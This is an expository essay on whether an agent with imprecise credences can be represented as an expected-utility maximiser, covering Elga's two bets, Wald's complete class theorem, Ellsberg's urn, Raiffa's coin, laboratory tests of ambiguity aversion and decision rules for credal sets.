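# Can an agent with imprecise credences be represented as an expected-utility maximiser in sequential decisions?

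## Imprecise credences and three meanings of "represented as an expected-utility maximiser"

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know what her options will lead to. In the standard theory, she has one probability function, which assigns a number to every proposition that matters to her choice. She picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Credences are degrees of belief, and an agent with imprecise credences has a set of probability functions instead of one. Whether she can still act as an expected-utility maximiser would depends a good deal on whether she makes one choice or several in a row.

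The philosopher Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, has an example that brings this out with very little arithmetic. Let H be some proposition, say that it will rain tomorrow. An agent gets two offers, one right after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

She knows in advance that she will get both offers, and her opinion about the rain stays the same throughout. She cares only about money, and her utility is linear in dollars, so each additional dollar is worth as much to her as the last.

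If H has probability p, bet A is worth −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p dollars, so it is worth accepting when p is at most 0.6. Bet B is worth 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10 dollars, so it is worth accepting when p is at least 0.4. A textbook agent with p = 0.7 would refuse A, and one with p = 0.3 would refuse B. The two values add up to $5 whatever p is, so at least one is positive and no textbook agent would refuse both. Someone who refuses both passes up a sure $5, because one bet would win $15 and the other would lose $10.

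Bets A and B are the two sides of an even-money bet for $12.50, with $2.50 added to every payoff. If one side of a bet has expected value e, the other has −e, so an agent with a single probability always finds at least one side acceptable, and the extra $2.50 makes that side attractive. An agent who refuses both A and B must be unwilling to take either side of a bet, which is largely what imprecise credences are meant to allow.

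### Why hold a set of probabilities

Elga argues against imprecise credences, but he uses an example to show their appeal. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. If you are asked how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste, 54% seems no better an answer than 18% or 91%, and no symmetry or statistic helps you choose. Walley (1996) raises the same challenge in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, which compares ways for computer programs to handle uncertainty. He asks what precise probability you would give to the first ball drawn from an urn of coloured balls being red, if you know nothing else about the balls.

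Those who think that no single number is right in such cases model the agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls an agent's state of probability judgment her credal state, and "credal set" has become a common name for the set that models it, though some authors say "representor". If the set for the rain contains every function that puts p between 0.1 and 0.8, the expected value of Bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, depending on the function, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Authors usually assume that when the agent learns something, she conditions every function in the set on that evidence, leaving out any function that gave it probability zero.

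The main argument for credal sets is that they reflect how much evidence an agent has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this, following the philosopher James Joyce, with two coins. You know that one is fair and know nothing about the bias of the other. A textbook agent who reasons by symmetry gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, though she has a great deal of evidence about one and none about the other. An agent with credal sets assigns just 0.5 to the fair coin and everything from 0 to 1 to the unknown one. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the textbook agent's conditional probabilities already capture the difference, since one more toss will hardly change her 0.5 for the fair coin but will change her 0.5 for the unknown coin a lot. That seems right, but it does not explain why anyone might prefer to bet on the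 fair coin, since expected utility today depends only on today's 0.5.

Another reply is that the evidence may fix an exact probability that the agent is not clever enough to work out. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, rejects this for agents in general. Even one who reflects instantly and without effort may have no precise probability for a proposition, because reflection cannot replace missing information. Levi draws the same distinction more sharply, by contrasting two readings of a set of probability functions. On the "black box" reading, the agent has one true but hidden probability function, and the set contains the hypotheses about which one it is. On the reading he favours, the set is itself her state of belief, and every function in it is permissible for calculating expected utilities.

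If the agent were rational and had a single credence function that we couldn't observe, her choices would maximise expected utility by that function, and the only difficulty would be finding it. Refusing both bets would then clearly be a mistake. The interesting case is an agent whose credences consist of the whole set of functions.

She can also be described without probabilities, by the prices at which she will trade. In de Finetti's classic account of degrees of belief, an agent names one fair price for a gamble, at which she will either buy or sell. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, explains the extension that lets her name two. For a ticket that pays 1 euro if some proposition is true, she might pay up to 30 cents and ask at least 70 cents to sell. Between those prices she need not trade. Wheeler concludes that such an agent must avoid a sure loss but may forgo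 a sure gain. If that standard is correct, she may refuse both A and B. Elga thinks this is obviously not allowed, and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

### Trees, plans and dynamic consistency

A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they happen. A simple example begins with a weather forecast, which is either "wet" or "dry". The dry branch ends there, and the agent wins or loses nothing. On the wet branch, she can pay $70 for a ticket that is worth $100 if it rains, or decline. If she buys the ticket, she gains $30 if it rains and loses $70 if it doesn't.

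A plan specifies what the agent will choose at every choice point she might reach in a tree. This tree has two plans, "buy if the forecast is wet" and "decline if the forecast is wet". The agent can compare them before the forecast, and she can compare buying with declining again after a wet forecast. Dynamic consistency means that what she prefers in advance for a later choice point matches what she prefers when she reaches it.

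A textbook agent has this property automatically. Suppose the forecast is wet on 80% of the occasions when rain follows and on 20% of those when it does not, and that her p is 0.45. Her probability is 0.36 for a wet forecast followed by rain and 0.11 for a wet forecast followed by no rain, so the plan to buy is worth 0.36 × 30 − 0.11 × 70 = $3.10 to her in advance. After a wet forecast, her probability of rain rises to 0.36/0.47, or about 0.77, so the ticket is worth about $76.60 to her and she pays $70 for it. The two evaluations must agree because the advance value of the plan is the probability of reaching the choice (0.47) times the gain she expects once there ($6.60), and multiplying a gain by a positive number always gives a gain.

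Now suppose an agent whose credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8 faces the same tree. She needs a rule for choosing with this set, so suppose she uses the midpoint rule, which Elga considers, and values every gamble halfway between its lowest and highest expected values. Before the forecast, she values gambles just as the agent with p = 0.45 does, so she values the plan to buy at $3.10. After a wet forecast, she conditions each function in her set. The lowest probability of rain rises from 0.1 to about 0.31, and the highest rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. The midpoint is now about 0.62, so the ticket is worth about $62 to her and she declines to pay $70 for it. She is therefore dynamically inconsistent, even though each function in her set is dynamically consistent on its own.

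*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), a paper on agents with sets of priors, holds that dynamic consistency is important and that subjectively rational preferences should have it. Not everyone who works with credal sets agrees that an agent's later preferences must be so consistent with her earlier ones.

The two bets make a tree as well, a simpler one, because no news arrives in it. The agent chooses about A, then about B, and then it rains or it does not. She has four plans:

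| Plan | If H | If not H | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | 5 | p is from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only A | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25p | p is at most 0.4 |
| Accept only B | $15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | p is at least 0.6 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | 0 | never |

### Three things the phrase can mean

The claim that an agent "can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser" could mean that the representation reproduces a single choice, all of the agent's preferences, or everything she does in a decision tree.

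A **one-choice representation** is the weakest of the three. An agent has one if some single probability function makes the option she chose from her menu (the set of options open to her in one decision) best, or tied for best, in expected utility. For example, p = 0.7 represents her refusal of A when the menu is A or nothing, and p = 0.3 represents her refusal of B when the menu is B or nothing.

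Some choices fail this requirement. If the agent can take A, B or nothing, but not both bets, and she takes nothing, then no probability function makes her choice the best one. At p = 0.5 each bet is worth $2.50, and at any other p one of them is worth more. But taking nothing is better than A when p is above 0.6 and better than B when p is below 0.4, so if her set runs from 0.1 to 0.8, neither bet is better than taking nothing under every function in it. Whether she may take nothing depends on her decision rule. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), a study of rules for selecting options from a menu, compares two that give different answers here. Maximality permits an option unless another option has higher expected utility under every function in the set, so it permits taking nothing. E-admissibility permits only options that are best under at least one function in the set, so it forbids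 taking nothing.

A **ranking representation** requires one probability function that yields all the agent's preferences between pairs of options, including those she never gets to act on. The agent with the wide credal set fails this requirement before she makes any choice, if she prefers one option to another only when all her functions agree. She then has no preference between Bet A and nothing, since A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50. A textbook agent can also lack a preference, but only by being exactly indifferent, which for Bet A means p = 0.6. If a dollar is added to both payoffs of A, the textbook agent strictly prefers the bet to nothing. The imprecise agent still has no preference, since the improved bet is worth anything from −$4 to $13.50. Indifference about the improved bet would require p = 0.64, and no single probability function can give p both values. This is the standard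 test for telling options that an agent cannot compare from options that she finds equally good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it against the claim that no behaviour could reveal the difference.

Choosing from menus can also differ from ranking pairs because a rule for choosing need not order the options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), a survey of incomplete preferences, points out that E-admissibility selects the options that are best under some function but does not order the options, even partially. By definition, each choice made by an agent who follows the rule has a one-choice representation, but her choices need not reflect a ranking that a probability function could reproduce.

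An agent has a **plan representation** if there is one probability function, updated by conditioning as she learns, on which everything she does in a decision tree maximises expected utility. In the tree of the two bets, she learns nothing about the rain, so conditioning leaves p unchanged and the same p must fit both of her answers. If she refuses both bets, p would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, which is impossible. So she has a one-choice representation at each of the two moments but no plan representation. Elga insists that her opinion stays the same between the offers, because there would be no puzzle if it could shift from 0.7 to 0.3.

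Levi noticed this gap 25 years earlier and accepted it. Writing about two bets on an urn, he denies that a rational agent has "the slightest obligation" to optimise by the same probability function in two separate problems. Several functions are permissible, and some favour one option while others favour another, so she may use one today and a different one tomorrow. He adds that this changes when she faces the two problems jointly, because she then has a single menu of four combined options. Elga's agent has something in common with both cases. She makes her choices one at a time, as in separate problems, but she knows the whole menu of combinations from the start, as in the joint problem. Much of the disagreement about her is over which case hers resembles more.

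An agent can have a plan representation without a ranking representation, so the three representations are not ordered by strength. If the agent with the wide set, who cannot compare A with nothing, accepts both bets, then everything she does in the tree is best by p = 0.5. She therefore has a plan representation there, though her preferences have as many gaps as before. The midpoint agent has the opposite problem. She has a complete ranking of bets on the rain on each occasion, which fits p = 0.45 before the forecast and p = 0.62 after it, but conditioning does not lead from the first credence to the second.

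### Which function, and what it explains

None of the three definitions requires the representing probability function to belong to the agent's own credal set, though one might well want it to. Suppose her set has only two members, one with p = 0.2 and one with p = 0.8. At p = 0.2, accepting only A has an expected value of $10 and accepting only B has an expected value of −$5. At p = 0.8, these values are reversed. A cautious agent who picks the plan with the best worst case will accept both bets and take her sure $5. Her choice maximises expected utility for any p from 0.4 to 0.6, but not for 0.2, where accepting only A would have been better, or for 0.8, where accepting only B would have been. She therefore acts like an expected-utility maximiser, but with a probability that is not in her credal set.

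Levi would not allow the example, because he requires credal sets to be convex, meaning that a set containing two functions must also contain every weighted average of them. Here that would bring in 0.5. But convexity can conflict with judgments of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two functions that both treat propositions X and Y as independent. One gives each proposition probability 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their even average gives X and Y together a probability of 5/18, but independence would require 1/4. So an agent who is sure only that X and Y are independent cannot include all the averages in her set without giving up that judgment.

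If any probability function is allowed, the agent can sometimes be represented by one that is not a credible description of her. Suppose the midpoint agent pays $44 for a $100 rain ticket before the forecast, then refuses a second one at $70 after rain is forecast. Among functions that share her view of the forecast's reliability, the purchase requires a p of at least 0.44 and the refusal a p of at most about 0.37. A function with p = 0.5 on which the forecast is pure noise fits both acts, but she does not believe the forecast is noise.

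Even if a probability function in the agent's set fits her choices, it may have played no part in her decision. Weirich warns against confusing an attitude with the numbers that represent it, and the same caution applies to choices. An agent who accepts both A and B may simply have added up the payoffs and seen that she gains $5 whether or not it rains, without consulting any probability. Her choices fit any p from 0.4 to 0.6, but an observer would be wrong to infer that she holds one of these values. The observer learns more from an agent who refuses both. If she cares only about money, and her opinion about the rain did not change between the offers, then no single probability guided both choices.

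## Wald, Savage and Ellsberg, 1947 to 1961: one choice can be represented where a ranking cannot

An agent who could have either of Elga's bets, but takes nothing, makes a choice that fits no probability function. A simpler menu shows what is wrong with such a choice. Let H again be the proposition that it will rain, and measure payoffs in units of utility:

- Ticket A pays 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false.
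- Ticket B pays 0 if H is true and 1 if it is false.
- Ticket C pays 0.4 either way.

If H has probability p, ticket A is worth p and ticket B is worth 1 − p. The larger of these is always at least 0.5, so no p makes C the best ticket. But neither A nor B pays more than C both when H is true and when it is false. Comparing the tickets two at a time doesn't rule out C either, since C is better than A when p is below 0.4 and better than B when p is above 0.6.

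The trouble appears once the agent can toss a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. This is a mixture, an option that uses a random device with known chances to select among other options. Its expected payoff is 0.5 whether or not it rains, so it is better than C in both cases. The statistician Abraham Wald proved more generally that if a menu contains all its mixtures, any option that is best under no probability function is worse than some other option in every state.

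### Wald's theorem and its proof

Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) compares statistical procedures by their risk, or expected loss, at every possible value of an unknown parameter. A "Bayes solution" is a procedure that minimises the average risk under some prior probability distribution over those values. Wald's main result is that, under weak conditions, the Bayes solutions form an essentially complete class, which means that for every procedure outside the class, some procedure inside it is at least as good whatever the parameter is. So a statistician who refuses to hold a prior gives up nothing by using a procedure that someone with a prior would use. Wald and Wolfowitz's *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951) covers the case of finitely many distributions and decisions.

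The proof is short when there are finitely many states, each of which settles every fact that matters to the choice. With n states, each option is a list of n utilities, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), or a point in n-dimensional space. The menu is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its options. In each state, the agent values a mixture at the average of its components' utilities, weighted by their known chances. Option y beats option x if y has the higher utility in every state. The theorem is that in a convex menu, any option that no other option beats has the highest expected utility under at least one probability function.

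To prove it, let x be an unbeaten option, and let D be the set of all points that would beat x, whether or not they are on the menu. D is convex, because the average of two points that beat x also beats x. D and the menu have no point in common, since x is unbeaten. The separating hyperplane theorem says that a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) then runs between the two sets. In other words, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, and a number c such that

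- w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ ≤ c for every option y on the menu, and
- w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ ≥ c for every point d in D.

None of the weights is negative, because D contains points with arbitrarily high utility in any one state, and a negative weight on that state would push the weighted sum of some of those points below c. Dividing each weight by their total therefore gives non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is a probability function. Since x is on the menu, its weighted sum is at most c. There are also points of D arbitrarily close to x, so its weighted sum is at least c. The sum therefore equals c, and no option on the menu has a higher one, so x maximises expected utility under this probability function.

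The converse holds because an option that loses to another in every state has the lower expected utility under any p. In a convex menu, then, the unbeaten options are exactly those that are best for some p. If the menu is also closed (it includes its own limit points) and bounded, every beaten option loses to one that is itself unbeaten. This can fail without closure; for example, a menu of all sure payoffs below 1 has no unbeaten option.

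On a graph with utility if it rains on one axis and utility if it doesn't on the other, ticket A is the point (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.4, 0.4). Their mixtures fill the triangle between them. C lies below the edge from A to B, and any mixture of A and B that gives A a chance between 0.4 and 0.6 beats it. If C were (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above that edge and nothing would beat it. By the theorem, some probability function would then make C best, and any probability of rain p from 0.4 to 0.6 does so.

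Game theorists have their own version of this result. By a lemma that David Pearce published in 1984, a strategy is a best reply to some belief about the opponent if and only if no mixed strategy dominates it (Greinecker and Kuzmics 2022, *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*).

The proof does not depend on how the agent chose x. She may have a credal set, a rule of thumb or no opinion about the rain. As long as she avoids beaten options, her choice from a convex menu has a one-choice representation. This also holds when the menu's options are whole plans.

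### What Savage's theorem needs

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory begins with preferences over acts, which are functions from states to outcomes. The agent must rank all acts completely and transitively, including those that nobody will ever offer her. She must also obey the sure-thing principle, which Savage labelled P2. If two acts have the same outcomes wherever some proposition is true, her preference between them must not depend on what those shared outcomes are (as stated in Elga and Gustafsson's *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, 2026). Savage adds a few more axioms, including one requiring that the size of the prize not affect which proposition she would rather bet on.

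From these axioms he derives a probability function and a utility function that together reproduce every preference. This ranking representation provides much more than Wald's theorem, which supplies a probability function for one choice from one menu and may require a different one for the next menu.

Under the sure-thing principle, which seems plausible, an agent choosing between two options can ignore any event in which both pay the same. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, came up with a case in which many people do not ignore such an event.

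### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball, and you are to compare two pairs of bets. The probability of black, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | b |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1 − b |
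| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II, and IV to III. The first preference requires b to be less than 1/3. The second requires 1 − b to be less than 2/3, so b must be more than 1/3. No value of b satisfies both. The preferences still conflict if the agent doubts the count of red balls, because preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than black, and preferring IV to III requires the reverse.

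The sure-thing principle rules out preferring bet I to bet II while also preferring bet IV to bet III. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Raising that shared payoff to $100 turns I into III and II into IV, so anyone who prefers I to II ought to prefer III to IV.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that reasonable people make these choices and stand by them on reflection. He wrote in his abstract that an observer could not infer probabilities from their choices, "even approximately or qualitatively". Still, he thought the behaviour was deliberate and orderly, and said a simple decision rule could describe it.

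Maximin expected utility is one rule that produces the pattern. It picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Suppose the set contains every b from 0 to 2/3 and the prize is worth one unit of utility. Bet I then has an expected utility of 1/3 whatever b is, while II's could be as low as 0. Bet IV has an expected utility of 2/3 whatever b is, while III's could be as low as 1/3. So the agent prefers I to II and IV to III. Her preferences have no gaps, because the lowest expected utilities rank every bet. She lacks a ranking representation because her ranking violates the sure-thing principle, whereas the agent in the two-bets example lacked one because she could not compare some of her options.

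### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied in the same year. His reply is easiest to follow with the two urns that Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) used in the laboratory in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. One urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls. The other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. You may bet on white from the first urn, or on green or yellow from the second, for the same prize. Many people bet on white, but if they accept that its probability is 49%, their choice fits no probability function, because at least one of green and yellow must have a probability of at least 50%.

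Raiffa advises tossing a fair coin and betting on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. You then win on heads if the ball is green and on tails if it is yellow. Your chance is 50% either way, so tossing the coin is better than betting on white in every state. The choice is the same as the menu of three tickets, with 0.49 in place of 0.4.

The coin argument also applies to the three-colour urn. Suppose someone chooses one bet from each pair, and a coin then decides which choice counts, heads for the first pair and tails for the second. Someone who picks I and IV wins on heads if the ball is red, and on tails if it is black or yellow. Someone who picks II and III wins on heads if the ball is black, and on tails if it is red or yellow. Whatever the colour of the ball, both people have a 50% chance of $100. If bets II and III paid $101, picking them would be better than picking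 I and IV for every colour.

A defender of Ellsberg's choices can object to the order in which Raiffa considers the uncertainties. If you consider the coin first, heads gives you a bet on green and tails gives you a bet on yellow. Either way, you hold a bet at unknown odds, which is what you wanted to avoid. The 50% appears only if you hold the colour of the ball fixed and then consider the coin.

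This view is built into the Anscombe-Aumann framework, which most of the literature uses and in which an option assigns known chances of outcomes to each state. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) draw attention to what it leaves out. For example, a bet that a coin lands heads and a bet that the coin and a ball "match" (heads with red or tails with black) both give a 50% chance of winning whatever the ball's colour. The framework therefore treats them as the same option, and the agent has to be indifferent. In Savage's framework, a state includes both the coin and the ball, so an agent could regard a match as more uncertain than heads. The proof of Wald's theorem above follows Raiffa's approach, because it values a mixture in each state by averaging over the random device. Anyone who rejects that step can keep betting on white, but then has to explain why a 50% chance of winning, whatever the ball's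 colour, is not better than a 49% chance.

### What one choice can reveal

Economists call the dislike of bets at unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, asks what Wald's theorem implies for an observer trying to detect this aversion. He calls an agent who follows Wald's approach a "Waldian". Her preferences over acts may conflict with expected utility, yet she always chooses as if she maximised it. This holds even if she uses Wald's minimax rule, which picks the procedure with the smallest worst-case risk.

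In the standard models of ambiguity aversion, including maximin expected utility, an agent never chooses an option that another option on the menu beats. If the menu is convex, Wald's theorem then implies that her choice is best under some probability function. An observer who sees only this choice therefore cannot tell whether she was averse to ambiguity or had a precise credence.

An earlier working paper, *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* (Kuzmics 2014), argues that no experiment can test more than whether the agent evaluates known chances by expected utility, if she can randomise. This includes experiments with several choices, like Ellsberg's. With the three-colour urn, if a coin decides which of the two choices counts, she faces a single menu of four combinations. Picking I and IV is then no evidence against expected utility, because all four combinations tie at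 b = 1/3. If II and III pay a dollar more, a maximin agent who considers the whole menu switches to them, and b = 1/3 fits that choice too.

These results require the agent to abide by the outcome of the coin. Suppose it lands heads and she now holds a bet on green. If her credal set contains low probabilities for green, under maximin she would rather bet on white, which has a known 49% chance of winning. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that she will want to keep tossing, and may end up betting on white after all. So tossing her own coin does not make her menu convex if she is free to reconsider. The mixture is an option only if someone else carries it out or she is bound to it in some other way. Otherwise she may choose white, and then even that single choice cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

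Financial markets can provide the binding commitment. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider a risk-neutral trader who may buy or short-sell up to one unit of an asset that will be worth either −1 or 1. If her probabilities for the higher value range from 1/4 to 3/4, the asset's expected value ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and under maximin she stays out of the market at any price between those two values. Economists have used such abstention to explain why many people own no shares.

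But suppose she must place a limit order, an instruction that says in advance how much to trade at each price. Prices are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and carry no information about the asset's value. An order that abstains between −0.5 and 0.5 does worse than one that buys at every price below 0 and sells at every price above it. The second order has a 1/4 chance of buying an extra unit, at an average price of −0.25, and a 1/4 chance of selling an extra unit, at an average price of 0.25. The asset's value cancels out, so she gains 1/8 on average whichever value it has. The uncertain price randomises her trade as a coin would, and the market carries out the order. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that in their general model, too, whenever a random choice of orders would beat a given order, some single limit order also beats it. The trader therefore needs no coin, and her orders always fit expected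 utility with her own attitude to risk.

They also find that, for many models that use a set of probability functions, a function in the set's closed convex hull represents her. The hull contains the set's members, all their weighted averages, and the limits of those averages. For maximin expected utility, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the same result for any closed and bounded convex menu. The cautious agent who accepted both of Elga's bets, for example, had only 0.2 and 0.8 in her set, and their average of 0.5 fits her choice.

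### Looking for ambiguity aversion in experiments

Experimenters usually ask each subject several questions, then pay for one of the answers, chosen at random. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) tested whether this procedure unintentionally gives subjects Raiffa's coin. One bag held a red and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A correct bet on a colour paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one. Some subjects picked a colour and then made a single choice between the bags, and about 50% of them gave up the extra 20 cents to bet on the known bag. Others chose a bag for each colour, knowing that a die would determine which choice they were paid for. Only 25% to 29% of them showed the same aversion to the unknown bag.

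Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their answers as one combined choice, in which the die hedged their bets. They infer this from a comparison between groups and did not observe any individual subject change. Throwing the die before subjects chose, rather than after the chips were drawn, also made no difference, although someone who thinks about the die first should see no hedge in a throw that has already happened. In a follow-up, the experimenters prepared the unknown bag only after subjects had made their single choice, which should stop a mental coin toss from working as a hedge. This did not change behaviour either, so subjects do not seem to have been tossing coins in their heads.

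The bets on white, green and yellow test Raiffa's argument more directly. Kuzmics and colleagues offered some subjects his coin as a fourth option, which the experimenters would carry out. One video explained that the coin wins half the time for either colour of ball. Another pointed out that, whichever way the coin lands, the chance of winning is then unknown. Raiffa and his critics disagree over which of these ways to view the coin. When the coin was offered, 37% of subjects bet on white without the videos and 23% after watching both. When it was not offered, the figures were 45% and 58%.

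That is roughly what one would expect of ambiguity-averse people who understand their menu, since white loses to another option only when the coin is available. The increase from 45% to 58% is weak evidence by itself, because each group had only about 60 people. The gap between 23% and 58% is much stronger statistical evidence, though the experimenters thought of testing it only after seeing the data. The 23% who bet on white after watching both videos, when the coin was available, made a choice that neither expected utility nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion allow.

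In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022), the order of two draws serves as the coin. Subjects learned that they would see two balls drawn with replacement from the green-and-yellow urn before a third draw decided their bet. They had to state in advance which bet they wanted after each possible pair. Green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so betting green after one and yellow after the other wins half the time in those cases, against 49% for white. Even so, 18 of the 27 subjects chose instructions that were worse than another available set. The most common choice, which 13 of them made, was to bet on white after either mixed pair. This lowers the chance of winning $10 by at most half a percentage point, so it may reflect inattention more than preference. However, the experimenters carried out the instructions,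 so a lack of commitment can't explain the result.

All these inferences assume that subjects accept the stated odds. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a 2000 result by Lo that no single choice can reveal a violation of Savage's axioms unless one restricts the subject's preferences. Someone who bets on white might believe that white has a probability above 49%, whatever the experimenter tells her. Pairs of choices help because no probabilities can explain choosing both I over II and IV over III. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) applies the idea to investment portfolios. It describes choices from two budget sets that no single prior can explain, given that one of the three states has a known probability of 1/3.

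Some people's choices do not fit the Anscombe–Aumann framework, in which Raiffa's argument works. Oechssler and Roomets (2021), in *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, had subjects bet on the joint outcome of an ambiguous urn and a fair coin. More than a third made choices that no preferences within the framework could produce. Those subjects apparently do not value a coin toss between two bets at the average of the two in each state, and Wald's theorem gives no reason to expect their choices to fit a probability function.

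## Decision rules for sets of probabilities, 1974 to 2010

Wald's theorem shows that every unbeaten choice from a convex menu maximises expected utility under some probability function. But it doesn't specify which option an agent with a credal set should choose. Between 1974 and 1991, several authors proposed rules for making that choice, three of which recur throughout the later debate.

Tickets A, B and C, which pay 1 if it rains, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.4 either way, are enough to tell the rules apart. Suppose the agent's credal set contains every probability of rain p from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected utilities of A and B then each range from 0.3 to 0.7. Write P for the credal set, M for the menu and Eₚ(x) for the expected utility of option x under p. The rules permit x under these conditions:

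- **E-admissibility:** there is a p in P such that Eₚ(x) ≥ Eₚ(y) for every y in M.
- **Maximality:** for every y in M, there is a p in P such that Eₚ(x) ≥ Eₚ(y).
- **Maximin expected utility:** the lowest value of Eₚ(x) over P is at least as high as the lowest value of Eₚ(y), for every y in M.

The formulas in *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice* (Troffaes 2007) show that the conditions for E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of "there is a p" and "for every y". E-admissibility requires a single probability function p that makes x at least as good as every rival y, while maximality allows a different p for each rival. Ticket C is maximal because it is at least as good as A when p is low and at least as good as B when p is high. It is not E-admissible, because no single p makes it at least as good as both.

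| Rule | Permits from A, B and C | Permits if the menu also has all mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B and C | A, B and every mixture of A and B |
| E-admissibility | A and B | A, B and every mixture of A and B |
| Maximin | C | only the fair coin toss between A and B |

Maximin picks C from the three tickets because A and B could each be worth as little as 0.3. The coin toss is worth 0.5 under every p, so maximin picks it over C once it is available.

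Levi (1974), in *On indeterminate probabilities*, introduced E-admissibility, though the statistician I. J. Good had suggested something similar in 1952. Maximality entered the theory of imprecise credences mainly through Walley's 1991 book on statistical reasoning, though Amartya Sen and Hans Herzberger had already defended it for incomplete preferences in general. Levi allowed maximality in special cases in 1980, but Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, reports that he gave it up because of criticism from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed maximin for sets of probabilities in 1982, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided its standard axioms in 1989.

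A slightly larger example comes from Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere from 0.28 to 0.7, and the agent has six options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | maximality, E-admissibility |
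| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none of the three |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | none of the three |

Option 5 is in the same position as ticket C. No other single option has a higher expected value than option 5 under every function in the set, but a random device that picks option 2 with a 20% chance and option 3 with an 80% chance gives 2.4 on average, on either heads or tails.

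Maximality is the most permissive of the three rules. It permits every E-admissible option, because no rival has higher expected utility under the probability function that makes the option best. It also permits every maximin choice, because a rival that was better under every function in a closed credal set would also have a higher minimum expected utility.

The rules also differ when new information lets the agent rule out some probability functions. Maximality and E-admissibility then permit no option from a given menu that they previously excluded. Maximin usually selects one option however little she knows, and it may select a different one if the credal set shrinks. Troffaes thinks maximin suits someone who wants only the most pessimistic solution and does not mind overlooking other reasonable ones.

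### Maximality and small improvements

Under maximality, an agent prefers one option to another only when every probability function in her set gives it higher expected utility. In *Knightian decision theory*, the economist Bewley (1986) used the same kind of preference to make sense of Frank Knight's distinction between risky random variables, whose probability distributions are known, and uncertain ones, whose distributions are not. Bewley dropped the Anscombe-Aumann theory's assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options, and added an "inertia" assumption that she accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo.

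Suppose she holds ticket B and someone offers her A for it. The swap is worth 2p − 1, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so she has no preference and keeps B. If 0.05 is added to both of A's payoffs, the range becomes −0.35 to 0.45, and she still has no preference. As with Elga's bets, she cannot be indifferent both times, because indifference would require p = 0.5 for the first offer and p = 0.475 for the second.

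Inertia makes the gaps visible in her choices. If she holds B, she won't exchange it for A unless the bonus exceeds 0.4, and she would need the same bonus to exchange A for B. Even with a bonus of only 0.05, no single probability can explain both refusals. Refusing the improved A while holding B requires p to be at most 0.475, and refusing a similarly improved B while holding A requires p to be at least 0.525. Her choices depend on which ticket she starts with, although she may have no attachment to either.

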